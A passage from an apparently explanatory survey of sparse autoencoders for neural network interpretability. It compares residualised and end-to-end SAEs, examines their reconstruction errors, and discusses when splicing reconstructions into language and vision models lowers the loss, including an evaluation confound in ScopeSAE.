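Residualised SAEs are a clearer case. Much of the activation at one layer can be predicted from an earlier layer, and *RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses this. It fits a linear map (plus an offset) from one selected layer to the next, and trains the later layer's SAE only on what the map can't predict. To reconstruct the later activation, it applies the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output.

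On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with between 40 and 320 active latents per layer, the residualised SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%). But they gave a lower loss at every sparsity level when each SAE received activations from the unmodified model and its reconstruction replaced them. With 320 active latents per layer, the residualised SAEs raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.40.

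Results were more mixed when each SAE processed activations already changed by the ones before it. Ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, while residualised SAEs did better with 160 or 320. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because a later residualised reconstruction also uses the active latents of earlier layers. Even so, residualised SAEs lose more variance but cause less damage, so much of the variance that ordinary SAEs reconstruct must matter little for prediction.

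End-to-end SAEs are trained directly on the effect of splicing. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction loss with the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after splicing, and kept the sparsity penalty. At the same average L0, splicing in end-to-end SAEs increased GPT-2 small's loss by less than 45% of the increase from ordinary SAEs. One end-to-end SAE with an average L0 of 27.5 raised the loss about as much as an ordinary SAE with an average of 69.4.

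The end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were much further from the original activations than an ordinary SAE's, at the SAE's layer and all later layers. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions through different computations. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues tried a second version that also penalises errors in later layers, to discourage the model from using different computations. It kept most of the benefit of end-to-end training, and its errors in the last layers were close to those of an ordinary SAE.

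Lee and Heimersheim tested these errors by stretching or shrinking them. For ordinary SAEs, the model's predictions changed at nearly the same rate as with the mixtures. For both end-to-end versions, the predictions changed very little until the error reached a length of around 50, then changed rapidly. End-to-end training had apparently put the error in directions where changes below that length have little effect on the predictions.

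End-to-end SAEs show that a reconstruction error can be large without increasing the model's loss much, but we can't infer from this what an ordinary SAE's error consists of. The end-to-end SAE may do better because it learned important features that the ordinary one missed, or because it learned to compensate for its own mistakes on features they both learned.

### When splicing improves the model

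If the SAE error is crosstalk that the model itself produced, removing it should lower the model's loss. Earlier layers would have written many weak false features into the activation, and an SAE that reconstructs only the real features would remove them. KL divergence would still rise, because it measures any change in the predictions, including improvements. The loss might not fall, however, if later layers have learned to correct for the crosstalk's average effect, because removing the crosstalk would then introduce new errors.

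Delisle and Tan tested nine language models, and splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss in all of them. Crosstalk could still make up part of the error, but any benefit from removing it was too small to outweigh the other damage from splicing.

In vision models, splicing in a reconstruction sometimes lowers the loss. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, found this at some layers after training SAEs on CLIP, which matches images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. In one set of TopK SAEs, trained on the token that CLIP uses to summarise an image, the improvement was larger in later layers. They suggest that the SAEs remove noise, but say that the mechanism is unclear. Alternatively, the SAEs may have adapted the activations to their own training data, ImageNet, which is much narrower than CLIP's.

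In language models, Anders and Bloom found individual LAMBADA passages where splicing in a reconstruction made the correct word more likely. Some latents were active more often when splicing helped than when it hurt. But almost any disturbance will help on some passages by chance, and the SAEs reduced performance on average.

With 64 active latents, splicing in reconstructions from ScopeSAE, the method of Zeng and colleagues, lowered the average loss of Llama 3.2 1B by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE increased it by 0.10. However, ScopeSAE uses the correct next token to choose the layer for each splice, which could lower the loss by itself. Suppose splicing at either of two layers raises or lowers the log-probability of the correct token by 0.3, independently and with equal chance, so that neither has any effect on average. Choosing the better layer for each token would still lower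 the average loss by 0.15 nats. ScopeSAE estimates each layer's importance instead of trying every splice, so it may benefit less than this. Choosing the layer using the model's own most likely next token would be a fairer test, because the choice would not use the correct token.
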